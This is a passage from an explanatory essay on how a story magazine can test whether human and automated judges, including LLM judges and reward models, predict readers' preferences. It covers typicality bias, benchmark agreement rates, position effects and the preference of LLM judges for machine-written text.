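The researchers looked for features of the stories that predicted these ratings. Experts favoured stories whose meaning was far from that of other stories with the same cue words, while non-experts and LLM judges rated such stories lower. Non-experts and LLM judges also gave higher ratings to stories with more different words, but this had no detectable effect on experts' ratings. The analysis pooled human and AI stories, and the AI stories used more different words and were more alike. Anyone who preferred the AI stories for some other reason would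 show the same pattern, so the result doesn't establish that untrained readers mistake vocabulary for creativity.

The experts and non-experts may have disagreed partly because the experts read far more. Each expert rated all 431 stories, while a non-expert rated about 14 on average. The phrase "in the heart of the" appeared 33 times in the AI stories, whereas no five-word phrase appeared more than twice in the human ones. Such repetition would bother someone who had read two hundred AI stories more than someone who had read seven. The experts also identified the author correctly 94% of the time, so the test was hardly blind for them.

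Chakrabarty and colleagues ran a stronger comparison in 2025 with 28 experts and 516 lay readers. The experts were writers from leading American Master of Fine Arts (MFA) programmes in creative writing, and the lay readers were college graduates. The MFA writers and three AI models each wrote excerpts of up to 450 words in the style of famous authors such as Han Kang and Salman Rushdie. Both groups then read unlabelled pairs of one human and one AI excerpt and chose the better written.

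When the models worked from instructions and sample passages alone, the MFA readers strongly preferred the human excerpts, choosing the AI ones about 27% of the time, while the general readers chose the AI ones about 57% of the time. The odds ratios, which divide the AI excerpt's odds of winning by the human excerpt's, were 0.13 for the MFA readers and 1.82 for the general readers. The researchers then fine-tuned GPT-4o (trained it further) on the complete works of each of 30 living authors. After that, both groups preferred the AI excerpts, the MFA readers in 58% of comparisons and the general readers in 70%.

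The change shows that the experts had no fixed objection to machine writing. Before fine-tuning, an AI-text detector recognised 97% of the AI excerpts, and the more detectable an excerpt was, the less the MFA readers liked it. Clichés accounted for part of this effect. After fine-tuning, the detector caught only 3%, and the effect largely disappeared. General readers showed no such effect even before fine-tuning. One reservation is that the MFA readers had also written the competing human excerpts, though none judged their own.

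The MFA readers also agreed with each other more than the general readers did. For writing quality in the first round, Fleiss' kappa (κ), which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for unanimity, was 0.41 among the MFA readers and 0.08 among the general readers. The general readers' 57% is therefore an average across people who agreed with each other only slightly more often than chance.

Marco and colleagues argue that such disagreement explains why studies of AI writing contradict each other. They combined five datasets, with 1,471 stories and 101 readers, and measured 17 features of each story, including sentence length, variety of vocabulary and changes in emotion. They then trained a separate small model to predict each reader's preferences and compared which features mattered most. The readers fell into two groups: mostly lay readers, who gave weight to readability and richness of language,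 and mostly experts, who cared more about how themes developed and how emotion rose and fell. But expert and lay readers mostly came from different datasets, so some of the difference between them may come from the stories they read. In two of the expert datasets, readers compared AI stories with professional writers' work, while one group of lay readers compared a small model's stories with those of average writers.

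### Typicality bias

Raters also tend to favour whatever seems familiar, a tendency called typicality bias. Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Verbalized Sampling*, connect it with older findings in psychology: people like things more after repeated exposure, and they tend to take text that is easy to process for true and good. To express the bias mathematically, *Verbalized Sampling* splits the reward, which is the score that people's choices imply, into quality and familiarity:

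$$r(x,y) = r_{\text{true}}(x,y) + \alpha \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x) + \epsilon(x)$$

Here x is the instruction and y is the text. The term $r_{\text{true}}$ is how good the text really is for the task. The term $\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)$ measures how typical the text is, using the probability that a base model, one trained only to continue existing text, would write it. The noise term ε is the same for every response to one instruction, so it cancels when people compare two stories written from that instruction. If α is above zero, people favor more typical text.

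Suppose two stories are equally good, a base model is four times as likely to write A as B, and α is 0.5 (an invented value). The difference in reward is 0.5 × log 4, or about 0.69. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, people would then choose A 67% of the time. A reward model trained on many such choices would learn to score A higher, which would correctly predict its raters' choices.

The bias grows when developers use such rewards to train a writing model. In the standard method, training seeks the highest reward but charges a penalty, with weight β, for moving away from the base model. The best solution to that trade-off multiplies the base model's probability for each text by $\exp(r/\beta)$. Substituting the formula for r gives

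$$\pi^*(y \mid x) \propto \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)^{\gamma}\,\exp\!\left(\frac{r_{\text{true}}(x,y)}{\beta}\right), \qquad \gamma = 1 + \frac{\alpha}{\beta}$$

Among equally good stories, only the first factor matters. If α equals β, γ is 2, and story A's 4-to-1 advantage becomes 16 to 1. If β is a quarter of α, γ is 5 and the advantage becomes 1,024 to 1. Many different creative texts may be equally good, and this effect turns a mild preference among them into near-uniform output. The bias may affect the magazine's selection twice, first in the model that writes its hundred stories and again in a reward model that shortlists them.

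To test whether α is positive, the researchers used HelpSteer, a collection of chatbot answers that people had rated for correctness and overall helpfulness. They formed 6,874 pairs of answers with the same prompt and correctness score, and found that the more typical answer tended to get the higher helpfulness rating. They estimated α at 0.57 with one base model and 0.65 with another, each with a margin of 0.07. This is decent evidence for chatbot answers, but equally correct answers can still differ in clarity, and a clear answer may also be a typical one, so some of the measured bias could be a sound preference for good explanation. The size of the effect is more uncertain for stories.

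*Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) notes that even a perfect estimate of annotators' preferences can preserve their typicality bias, so a larger sample would not solve the problem. It also reports that some models produce output more varied than the human text they are meant to match, so a loss of variety isn't inevitable.

More novel Artbreeder images received slightly more likes, which suggests that people don't simply like the familiar, but users were slightly less likely to remix them. An image one standard deviation more novel had about 1% fewer remixes, and one a standard deviation more complex had about 7% fewer. Novel images also tended to produce novel remixes, which attracted more likes. Users were therefore less likely to choose the starting points that led to more popular results, though I estimate from the published figures that a more novel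 starting image adds only about 2% to a remix's likes by this route.

People choose differently because liking and remixing are different tasks. A simple image may be easier to build on, much as musicians often sample plain drum breaks, and the party's instructions ask users to keep some aspect of the original. Youngblood, Nusz and Simon warn that their model explains only 9% of the variation in remixes. Still, among the same users on the same site, novelty was related to likes and remixes in opposite ways. A magazine that wants stories people enjoy should measure how much readers enjoy them, not how often readers copy or adapt them.

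### Whether the average vote is the right standard

Preference data is the only direct evidence of what an audience likes. The only way to know how well a rubric or a critic's opinion predicts readers' enjoyment is to ask readers. Expert verdicts are also preference data, but from fewer people. Even Davis, who thinks it "close to being an objective truth" that Whitman's real poem is better than the imitation, grants that preferring the cheerful AI poem may be perfectly reasonable. An editor who overrules readers for their own good may improve the magazine but lose its readers.

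But the story with the highest average rating may be one that nobody loves. Suppose ten readers all give story A 6 out of 10, while four of them give story B 10 and the other six give it 2. A wins on average rating, 6 to 5.2, and in a head-to-head vote, six to four. Yet the four readers who loved B may be the ones who renew their subscriptions. Such splits are likely to be common when readers agree as little as Chakrabarty's general readers did.

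Votes on single stories also miss effects that build up over time. A reader who enjoys one story set in the heart of a bustling city may not want thirty, and daily votes don't record that. A rating given after one reading also misses what a difficult piece offers on the second. In the 1920s the critic I. A. Richards gave students thirteen unsigned poems. Davis quotes George Orwell's account of the results, in which the students praised bombast by Alfred Noyes and responded coldly to a sonnet by John Donne. If the magazine's purpose is to find the next Donne, those students' votes would have misled it.

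For most magazines, the sensible compromise is to treat readers' votes as evidence of what readers like and let the editor decide how much popularity should count. An editor might reject anything most readers dislike, then choose among the rest by taste.

### Choosing whose preferences count

The magazine should decide whose preferences define success before it collects any data, because afterwards it will be tempted to trust whichever group agrees with it. Chakrabarty and colleagues registered their hypotheses and both groups of readers in advance, so they could not quietly drop a group whose answer was inconvenient. The magazine can do the same in one page that names the readers and the question it will ask them. If the aim is to keep subscribers, it should ask a random sample of them which story they would rather find in tomorrow's issue. Asking which story is more creative would encourage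 them to judge as critics. Paid strangers are a poor substitute for subscribers, even when they answer honestly.

The number of people needed depends on how much they agree. If κ approximates the correlation between two readers' choices, a standard formula gives the reliability of the average of k readers:

$$\text{reliability} = \frac{k\,\kappa}{1+(k-1)\,\kappa}$$

Three MFA readers with κ = 0.41 reach a reliability of 0.68, and general readers with κ = 0.08 need a panel of about 24 to match that. The larger panel isn't necessarily cheaper. Chakrabarty and colleagues paid each MFA reader $7.50 per quality comparison, or $22.50 for three, and paid general readers about $15 an hour. For $22.50, 24 general readers would have less than four minutes each, barely enough to read two 450-word excerpts. Even a reliable panel may be the wrong kind of people for the magazine to ask, because reliability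 shows only that a second panel of the same kind would probably agree with the first.

If both experts and subscribers matter, the magazine should keep their results separate and decide beforehand which group prevails when they disagree. If it pooled the votes of three experts and 24 subscribers, the experts would have little effect on the result. Each person should see the stories without author names or other people's votes, and in random order, since position can also affect a choice.

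When the standard is the editor's own taste, only the editor can supply the preference data. The magazine can record the editor's choices between, say, fifty pairs of stories, then present the same pairs a month later in a new order and without the earlier answers. If the editor reverses fifteen choices, those pairs are a poor test for any automated judge, and the editor may want to look at them a third time before calling either answer correct.

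## Measuring how well an automated judge predicts human choices

Once the magazine has decided whose preferences count, it can test an automated judge against them. The usual measure is pairwise agreement, the share of comparisons between two stories in which the judge picks the same one people did. Random guessing gives 50%. Published results for creative writing range from below 50% to just over 80%. These results depend heavily on who wrote the pieces and who compared them, so a small test on the magazine's own stories is more useful than any of them.

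### A test on the magazine's own stories

The magazine starts by sampling pairs of stories from its own pipeline. Both stories in a pair should answer the same instruction, since the judge will be used to choose between such stories. Half the pairs can be random and half can come from past shortlists, where the stories are closer in quality. The sample should exclude human-written stories because LLM judges may favour machine-written ones, as *The Limits of Automatic Evaluation of Creativity in Large Language Models* (2026) found. At 70% agreement, the margin of error is about six percentage points with 200 pairs. With 30 pairs it is about 16 points, which is wider than most differences between judges.

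Several people then choose between the stories in each pair. Five readers for each of 200 pairs make 1,000 choices, or about 25 hours of reading for stories of 150 words. One reader per pair would take a fifth of the time but would not show how often people agree, and this agreement limits how well any judge can do. Human–human agreement is the share of reader pairs who choose the same story, averaged over all the story pairs. If five readers split four to one, six of the ten possible reader pairs agree, and if they split three to two, four do.

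For a fair comparison, the magazine should also compute the judge's agreement with one reader at a time, because a combined verdict averages out individual quirks and is easier to match than one person's opinion. In *Improving Diversity in LLM Short Story Generation* (2026), people labelled 100 samples for qualities such as completeness, genre and tone. They agreed with each other 91.6% of the time, and an LLM judge agreed with their combined verdict 89.9% of the time. On the more subjective labels, the judge's agreement rate was slightly higher than the people's, but the judge was being compared with the combined verdict.

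The people and the judge also need the same rule about ties. *MindTailor* (2026), which tests a system for emotional support, distinguishes exact agreement, which counts "tie" as a third answer, from directional agreement, which leaves out every pair that either side called a tie. It cites a 2023 study in which people agreed with each other about 63% of the time by the first measure and 81% by the second. A judge that scored 75% would look better than people if compared with the first figure and worse if compared with the second. The magazine has to publish one story, so it can forbid ties.

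*Is the Judge Its Twin?* (2026) describes a check that needs no human choices. The judge compares stories with shuffled copies of themselves, and it passes if it prefers the intact version in at least 80% of pairs and the lower end of the 95% confidence interval is above 50%. In a pilot, the check worked with a prompt for the "better" story but failed with a prompt for the more "creative" one. A judge that fails isn't worth testing further, though passing reveals little about a judge's taste.

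The judge should see every real pair twice, with the stories in opposite order. If it picks the first story both times, it is responding to position, and the magazine can count the pair as half right. A judge that gives consistent verdicts may still predict human choices poorly. *The Effects of Incremental Instruction Delivery on Language-Model Creative Writing* (2026) compared an LLM judge with human reviewers on 30 pairs. The judge's verdict on creative quality stayed the same in 83.3% of pairs when the order changed, but it agreed with the reviewers in only 40.0%. Its verdict on whether a piece followed its instructions was less consistent (76.7%) but agreed with the reviewers more often (63.3%). The reviewers could call a tie, so 40% isn't necessarily worse than guessing, and each pair had only one reviewer. Even so, a judge that checks instructions well may be poor at judging which story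 is better.

A sensible explanation from the judge can't replace this test. Li, Wang and colleagues point out in *EnGRICH* (2026) that a judge with only two possible answers can reach the right one through an unreliable critique.

If the magazine tries several prompts for its judge, it should use some of the pairs to choose the best prompt and report the judge's agreement with readers on the rest, because the best prompt's score on the pairs used to choose it is partly luck. It should then break the result down by genre and by how close the readers' votes were.

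### From agreement to accuracy

The gain formula needs the judge's accuracy, ρ, which is a correlation and not a percentage of pairs. If quality and the judge's scores follow a joint normal distribution and the pairs are random, the two are related by

$$\text{agreement} = \frac{1}{2} + \frac{\arcsin(\rho)}{\pi}$$

The proof is geometric. Let D be the difference in quality between two stories, and let L be luck, unrelated to quality and with the same spread. The difference between the judge's scores is then $\rho D + \sqrt{1-\rho^2}\,L$. Plot D on one axis and L on the other. Because both are normal with the same spread, every direction from the origin is equally likely. One line through the origin divides the pairs by which story is better, and another divides them by which story the judge prefers. The angle between the lines is arccos(ρ), and the judge is wrong only in the two wedges between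 them, which fill a share arccos(ρ)/π of the circle. Subtracting that share from 1 gives the formula.

Solving for accuracy gives ρ = sin(π × (agreement − ½)).

| Agreement | Accuracy (ρ) |
|---|---|
| 50% | 0 |
| 55% | 0.16 |
| 60% | 0.31 |
| 66.7% | 0.50 |
| 73% | 0.66 |
| 80% | 0.81 |
| 90% | 0.95 |

The filter with ρ = 0.5 in the earlier example would therefore agree with readers on two thirds of random pairs, and the editor with ρ = 0.8 on about 80%.

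The conversion overestimates ρ when a benchmark leaves out pairs that people rated nearly equal, as benchmarks usually do, because the remaining pairs are easier. It underestimates ρ when human choices are noisy. If a single reader's taste has a correlation of r with the average reader's, and that reader's quirks are unrelated to the judge's errors, then the judge's correlation with that reader is r times its correlation with the average reader. By the same reasoning, two readers have a correlation of r² with each other, so the magazine can estimate r from its human–human agreement.

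For example, if readers agree with each other on 62% of pairs, r² is 0.37 and r is 0.61. A judge that agrees with single readers on 60% of pairs has a measured correlation of 0.31, and dividing by 0.61 gives 0.51. So a judge that looks only a little better than guessing may predict the average reader's taste as well as the filter in the example. Even a perfect judge would agree with any one of these readers on only about 71% of pairs. The correction fails if the judge's errors resemble the readers' errors, as when a striking first sentence sways both the judge and the particular readers on the panel. They will then agree more often without the judge being any better.

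### LitBench

To turn Reddit votes into usable comparisons, Fein and colleagues dropped stories with fewer than 10 upvotes, under 50 words or over 2,048 tokens (roughly 1,500 words), and pairs whose vote counts differed by less than 25%. They kept only pairs in which the story with more votes was posted later, so that extra time on the site could not explain its lead. The longer story won in 65% of the remaining pairs, so they removed pairs until longer and shorter stories won equally often. The 43,827 training pairs date from before 2023 and the 2,480 test pairs from 2023 onwards.

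This filtering helped more than collecting more pairs. Small reward models trained on hundreds of thousands of less carefully chosen pairs levelled off at 65% or 70% agreement, and those that reached 70% mostly just gave the longer story a higher score.

Claude 3.7 Sonnet did best among general models without special training in these 2025 tests, with 73% agreement, or ρ ≈ 0.66. GPT-4.1 reached 70%, and the much smaller Llama 3.1 8B reached 58%. Reward models trained on the Reddit pairs reached 78%, or ρ ≈ 0.77. In April 2026, *UniCreative* reported 80.7% for a trained judge that compares the two stories side by side.

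Fein and colleagues also found that training a judge to write out its reasoning first lowered its agreement to 72%. The training method may have been the reason, since their judge learned to imitate explanations written by GPT-4.1. In *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* (2026), which also used creative writing, judges trained by reinforcement learning to reason before answering were more accurate than judges that answered directly, and training by imitation produced a smaller gain.

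The follow-up study is closer to the magazine's situation, because machines wrote all the stories. GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o produced 64 stories for each of 40 prompts, and the best reward model ranked them. Then 46 online workers chose between the model's highest- and lowest-ranked stories for each prompt, with 10 to 13 workers judging each pair. They chose the highest-ranked story 56.4% of the time. The first version of the work, from July 2025, reported a 57% to 41% split and found that Claude 3.7 Sonnet performed at chance on these stories.

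That result is weaker than it sounds, because the best and worst of 64 stories should be much easier to tell apart than a random pair. If scores are normally distributed, the two lie about 4.7 standard deviations apart on the reward model's scale. If people prefer the top story just 56.4% of the time, the model's scores correlate at only about 0.05 with a single reader's taste. The correlation with average taste would be higher, perhaps 0.17 if these workers agreed as little as the general readers in Chakrabarty and colleagues' experiment, but still far below 0.77.

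The same reward model also did badly on five other collections of writing comparisons, which consist largely of machine-written text and edits of it. It scored 67% on one and between 47% and 54% on the other four. Part of what it learned was probably one forum's taste. Fein and colleagues looked for features that predicted the votes and found that winning stories had more inner reflection, self-referential storytelling and witty or darkly funny dialogue, and less invented lore and sustained first-person narration.

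### WritingPreferenceBench

In *Beyond Correctness*, Ying, Li and colleagues (2026) tried to remove the easy cues from their benchmark, WritingPreferenceBench, which has 1,200 English and 600 Chinese pairs of responses in eight broad genres. Twenty language models wrote five responses to each instruction, and an automated screen removed the roughly 15% that had serious grammatical errors or factual inconsistencies, or that ignored the instruction. Trained annotators scored the rest from 0 (unusable) to 3 (publishable). A pair entered the benchmark only if at least two of three annotators favoured the same response, the scores differed by at least one point and the lengths did not differ too much.

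Without those cues, 14 LLM judges averaged 53.9% (ρ ≈ 0.12) and seven reward models averaged 58.2% (ρ ≈ 0.25). The reward-model average may be unreliable because two models have identical English scores in seven of the eight genres, which looks like a copying error. The best reward model, RM-R1-Qwen2.5-7B, reached 81.8% in English and 73.3% in Chinese.

Ying and colleagues attribute that model's success to reasoning before it answers, but the evidence for this is thin. A related model of the same size also reasons first but scored only 56.8% in English. *Alternating Reinforcement Learning for Rubric-Based Reward Modeling in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026) tested another reasoning reward model, RRM-7B, on the same benchmark, and it scored 44.7%. Reasoning also didn't help the general LLM judges. Something else about the top model, perhaps its training data, must explain much of its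 lead.

Agreement also varied widely by genre. OpenAI's o3, at its high reasoning setting, agreed with the annotators on 72.0% of English poetry pairs and 21.7% of English script pairs. The percentages imply only 25 pairs of poems and 23 of scripts, so the true rates could be from about 52% to 86% for poems and 10% to 42% for scripts. Those ranges don't overlap, so the difference is unlikely to be due to chance. Thirteen of the 14 LLM judges scored below 50% on English scripts, which is worse than guessing, so they probably favored something in the scripts that the annotators disliked. A script producer could in principle do quite well by reversing these judges' choices, but it would be wiser to find out what led to them.

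Length also remained a cue. Preferred English texts averaged 1,450 words and rejected ones 840, although the medians were closer, at 962 and 792. A judge that simply favored longer texts might still do better than chance.

### Why the two benchmarks differ

The 73% on LitBench is the score of the best of ten general models, while the 53.9% is an average over a different set of models, but this explains little of the gap. Of the two models tested on both benchmarks, OpenAI's o4-mini scored 70.0% on LitBench and 56.6% on the English half of WritingPreferenceBench, and DeepSeek-R1 scored 71.0% and 49.3%.

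Removing errors probably explains only part of the fall, because when Fein and colleagues read 50 of their pairs, the losing stories were not typically ungrammatical or incoherent. Authorship seems more important. The LitBench stories were written by amateurs on a forum, who differ greatly in skill and imagination, whereas everything in WritingPreferenceBench was written by language models, whose work is more evenly competent. The LitBench follow-up study supports this explanation, since Claude 3.7 Sonnet's accuracy fell from 73% on people's stories to chance on stories by GPT models.

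The human standards differ too. A Reddit score adds up the votes of users who happened to see the story, while a WritingPreferenceBench label comes from a few annotators with eight hours of training in a rubric. Fein and colleagues also tuned the prompt for each family of models, and in some versions they explicitly asked which story would get more votes on Reddit. Ying and colleagues gave every judge the same prompt.

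The magazine's stories are machine-written and have already passed a filter for errors, so WritingPreferenceBench is the better guide to how an untested LLM judge would do on them. LitBench shows how much a judge can gain from training on thousands of choices by the same readers about the same kind of story, but few magazines have that many choices to train on.

### Newer models and order effects

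In June 2026, *Benchmarking LLM-as-a-Judge for Long-Form Output Evaluation* (Chen, Dong and colleagues, 2026) tested newer models on 263 pairs from WritingPreferenceBench, as part of a wider collection called LongJudgeBench. The researchers ran each pair in both orders and counted how often a judge chose the same position both times. Such a judge is right once and wrong once, so it scores exactly 50% on those pairs. The last column shows each judge's agreement on the remaining pairs, calculated by subtraction.

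| Judge (June 2026) | Agreement | Pairs decided by position | Agreement on the other pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B, with reasoning | 63.9% | 21.3% | 68% |
| Qwen3-32B, without reasoning | 61.6% | 16.0% | 64% |
| GLM-5.1 | 59.1% | 17.9% | 61% |
| Qwen3-Max | 58.8% | 43.0% | 65% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 58.4% | 62.0% | 72% |
| Kimi-K2.6 | 55.9% | 10.6% | 57% |
| GPT-5.2 | 52.7% | 46.0% | 55% |
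| GPT-4o-mini | 51.1% | 78.7% | 55% |

Kimi-K2.6 almost always chose the same piece when the order of a pair was swapped, but it disagreed with people almost as often as it agreed. DeepSeek-V4-Flash's choice depended on position in most pairs, but when it chose the same piece in both orders, it agreed with people 72% of the time. There were only about a hundred such pairs, and they were probably the easier ones. Testing each pair in a single order would have revealed none of this.

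A model's general ability was a poor guide to how well it predicted human choices. GPT-5.2 did worse than the small, older Qwen3-32B. A rubric raised GPT-5.2's score from 52.7% to 57.2%, but the other judges' scores stayed the same or fell slightly. The average score over all judges, with and without a rubric, was 57.8%, or ρ ≈ 0.24.

*DSArena* (November 2026) ran a similar test on data analyses by AI agents. Three models from autumn 2026, GPT-5.6 Luna, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and MiMo V2.6 Pro, compared 500 pairs of analyses and agreed with human votes on 66.2%, 67.2% and 66.6% of them, which the conversion formula puts at ρ ≈ 0.5. The models come from three different companies, so such close scores hint at a common limit, which could be noise in the human votes or a habit the models share. The choice of voter still affected the outcome, since the ranking of agents by each judge's choices only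 loosely matched the ranking by human votes. These results don't show how well the same models would predict human choices between stories.

### Correlations and cut-off scores

Some researchers ask the judge for scores and report their correlation with human scores. *Rethinking Creativity Evaluation* (Lu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) found a correlation of only 0.159, or 55% agreement by the conversion formula, but for research papers rather than stories. Conference reviewers had rated each paper's contribution to its field, and an LLM rated the same quality from the paper's introduction. GPT-4o had the highest correlation of any model, at 0.234. Disagreement among the reviewers probably explains some of the low correlation.

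The same work also tested whether an LLM judge could sort 300 film plots, counting the 150 by people as creative and the 150 by language models as uncreative. A plot passed as creative if the judge gave it at least 4 out of 5 for both logic and originality. Only three plots passed, all by people, so the judge sorted 51% of the plots correctly.

This makes the judge look worse than it was. Its average score was 2.69 for the human plots and 2.02 for the machine ones. Given the spread of the scores, and assuming they are roughly normal, a random human plot would outscore a random machine plot about 76% of the time. People who picked the more creative item from random pairs agreed with the labels 73% of the time across the three kinds of work that Lu and colleagues tested. Although the judge scored harshly, it ranked the plots tolerably well, and ranking is all that choosing a final piece requires.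 But telling human plots from machine ones is easier than choosing between two machine ones.

Inconsistent verdicts are a more serious problem for the magazine. When the same judge evaluated the same item three times, its verdicts were consistent only 40% of the time. In a test on solutions to practical problems, changing "conventional" to "unconventional" in the question produced contradictory verdicts on about 20% of items. The magazine should repeat part of its own test on another day and with a slightly different prompt.

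### Close pairs and divided readers

Automated judges agree with people less when the choice is harder. For *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) collected unusually many opinions on each item. They took 50 open-ended requests, such as one for a metaphor about time, and had 25 people rate each of 15 responses to every request. Another 25 people chose between the responses in each of ten pairs per request. The researchers then compared these opinions with scores from 56 language models, six reward models and four LLM judges. Human and automated ratings were less correlated among responses of similar quality and among responses that divided the raters. *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues, 2026) disputes other results from this work, about how alike the outputs of different models are.

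Accuracy falls partly because the pieces in a shortlist differ less from one another. This lowers the accuracy of any judge whose errors stay the same size, as it did for the editor in the earlier example. Jiang and colleagues suspect that training also contributes, because reward models mostly learn from pairs with a clear winner. They found that these models give quite different scores to responses that people on average like equally well.

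The five shortlisted stories are this kind of close call, so a judge's agreement with readers on random pairs will overstate how well it can make the final choice. The magazine can see by how much if it reports agreement separately for pairs that split its readers five to nothing, four to one and three to two. Some mistakes are also more serious than others. Picking the less popular story disappoints three of the five readers instead of two in a three-to-two pair, but all five instead of none in a five-to-nothing pair. A judge that often makes the second kind of mistake shouldn't choose the story, even if its average agreement is high.

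## Testing whether an automated judge favours its own style

Automated judges may disagree with readers partly because they consistently favour a certain kind of prose. Unlike random errors, such a bias doesn't average out over a year of issues. Researchers have mostly studied whether language models favour their own writing. Some models do, but others favour other models' writing, and the effect is smaller than early studies suggested. Many models share a preference for machine-written text in general, which can be much larger than the preference for their own.

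### Four preferences that look alike

Suppose the magazine starts collecting stories from two models, A and B, and from its readers, and uses A as the judge. If A keeps choosing its own stories, there are at least four possible reasons besides quality. A may favour text it wrote, which is self-preference in the strict sense. It may favour its whole model family, so a story by a smaller version of A would benefit too. It may favour machine-written text in general, which would help B's stories as much as its own. Or it may be responding to a label, such as a model's name in a filename.

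A judge's preference for its own style mostly makes no difference in the magazine's usual arrangement, because one model writes all hundred stories and a fixed bonus for that model's work leaves their ranking unchanged. The bonus matters when the candidates have different authors, or when it varies from one story to the next, for example because the judge favours the stories most typical of the model.

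Żatuchin (2026), in *A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text*, reanalysed a 2025 experiment by Laurito and colleagues to separate self-preference from a general taste for machine text. Five models each described the same products, research papers and films, then chose between a model's description and a person's. On products, every model chose GPT-4's description over the human one at least 77% of the time, while people did so 36% of the time. Żatuchin arranged the results in a grid of writers and judges and compared the cells where a model judged its own text with the other cells, which cancels out the overall appeal of each writer's text and each judge's overall leaning towards machine text. The remaining self-preference was 1.9 percentage points, with a 95% interval from −0.8 to 4.6, which rules out a large self-preference in this setting but not a small one.

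Automated judges have favoured their own model family when both candidates were machine-written. In *Who Judges Matters*, Awuni, Achenie and colleagues (2026) had models from four families judge answers to general chatbot prompts by other models from the same four families. Each family's answers received 3.4 to 8.4 percentage points more support from the judge in their own family than from the other judges. *Generating Constructive Feedback on Stories via Reinforcement Learning* (2026) found differences of 3.8 points for Gemma and 2.6 for LLaMA when models judged story feedback written by smaller models in their own families.

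### Familiarity, self-recognition and shared training data

The simplest explanation for self-preference is familiarity, meaning that a judge gives higher marks to text it finds easy to predict. The usual measure is perplexity. For a text of n words (strictly tokens, which can be parts of words), it is

$$\text{perplexity} = \exp\left(-\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\ln p_i\right)$$

where $p_i$ is the probability that the model gives to word i after reading the words before it. Suppose a story begins "The rain", and a model gives the next three words, "fell on rooftops", probabilities of 0.5, 0.25 and 0.125. Their product is 1/64, whose cube root is 1/4, so the perplexity is 4, as if the model had been choosing among four equally likely words each time. If the rain falls on accordions instead, and the model gives "accordions" a probability of 0.001, the perplexity rises to 20. A judge that rewards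 low perplexity prefers the rooftops.

Awuni and colleagues measured how predictable each judge found the opening of each answer. Their figures correspond to a perplexity of about 2 for answers from the judge's own model family and about 4 for the others (lower is more predictable). When they controlled for this difference, the judges' estimated preference for their own family shrank by 61%. They don't treat this as proof that familiarity causes the preference.

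Other results suggest that familiarity is only part of the explanation. *Fairness or Fluency?* (2026) had judges compare answers in different languages and found a correlation of only about −0.3 to −0.4 between differences in perplexity and the judge's preference. *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) measured self-preference among the quarter of outputs most predictable to each judge. The ratio, where 1 means no self-preference, was still 1.48 on coding tasks, though only 1.03 on medical ones.

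The same work asked nine judges to guess which outputs were their own. Self-preference was stronger for the outputs they recognised, which supports the idea that a judge favours text because it recognises it as its own. But an output that is easy to recognise is probably also typical of the model, so the effects of recognition and familiarity are hard to separate. Żatuchin also cites two studies in which ten models showed no consistent ability to recognise their own text.

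Shared training data could produce the same preferences without any recognition. Models in one family learn from much of the same material, and developers often train one model on another's output, so a judge may share stylistic tendencies with a model whose writing it can't identify. In *Beyond the Surface*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2025) name two factors that influence self-preference, the judge's later training data and the style of the text. Shared training might also explain why all five models in Laurito's experiment favoured GPT-4's product descriptions.

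Of these mechanisms, familiarity is the most likely to affect a magazine whose stories all come from one model. It would raise the most predictable of the hundred stories in the ranking, even if the judge could not identify their author.

### A hundred human stories and a hundred machine ones

In *The Limits of Automatic Evaluation of Creativity in Large Language Models*, Tutone, Franceschelli and Musolesi compared how an LLM judge and people rated the same 200 short stories. They randomly selected 100 human-written stories from a Reddit writing forum. Five recent models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, wrote 20 stories each in response to other prompts from the forum. Neither the people nor the judge knew who had written each story. Both rated the stories from 1 to 5 on 11 dimensions, and the judge rated each dimension in a separate call so that one score could not influence the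 next.

| Dimension | People: human stories | People: AI stories | LLM judge: human stories | LLM judge: AI stories |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Authenticity | 3.27 | 3.50 | 4.42 | 4.97 |
| Effectiveness | 3.32 | 3.48 | 4.61 | 5.00 |
| Elaboration | 3.17 | 3.54 | 4.86 | 5.00 |
| Fluency | 3.44 | 3.63 | 4.43 | 5.00 |
| Flexibility | 3.04 | 3.23 | 4.34 | 4.98 |
| Novelty | 3.03 | 3.18 | 4.20 | 4.90 |
| Originality | 3.13 | 3.18 | 4.68 | 5.00 |
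| Surprise | 3.20 | 3.07 | 4.77 | 4.90 |
| Usefulness | 3.03 | 3.12 | 3.53 | 4.07 |
| Value | 2.90 | 3.08 | 4.65 | 5.00 |
| Overall creativity | 3.16 | 3.27 | 4.90 | 5.00 |

People saw little difference between the two groups. Only the differences in authenticity and elaboration were statistically significant, and both favoured the AI stories. The judge rated the AI stories significantly higher on all 11 dimensions.

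The judge gave every AI story 5 out of 5 for creativity and for five other dimensions. This ceiling effect makes the strength of its preference hard to measure. The human stories averaged 4.90 for creativity, so the AI stories could be ahead by at most 0.10, about the same as the 0.11 gap in people's ratings. The bias is clearer on dimensions where the judge gave human stories lower marks. It put the AI stories 0.70 ahead on novelty, compared with 0.15 for people, and 0.57 ahead on fluency, compared with 0.19. The ceiling is also a problem for a magazine, because a judge that gives every AI story full marks for creativity can't narrow them down to a shortlist of five.

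Tutone and colleagues used only one judge, Meta's open-weight Llama 3.3 70B. It wrote none of the stories, so they measured a preference for machine-written text, not the self-preference they describe. This preference might be weaker or stronger in other models. Each story received only about 2.2 human ratings on average. Most raters were native Italian speakers, and Gemini 3 Pro translated the human stories for those who read them in Italian. The translation may have made the human and machine stories seem more alike to people.

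The judge's scores also offer some support for the familiarity explanation. Scores on every dimension, even originality and novelty, fell as perplexity rose. Among the AI stories alone, though, the correlation was very weak and in the opposite direction, so the overall pattern may mostly reflect the difference between human and AI stories.

### Why a high win rate is not proof of bias

If model A chooses its own stories over B's in 70% of comparisons, A's stories may simply be better. Chen, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?*, avoided this ambiguity by using mathematics, factual questions and programming tasks, whose answers can be checked. They had 11 models compare their own answers with those of seven others.

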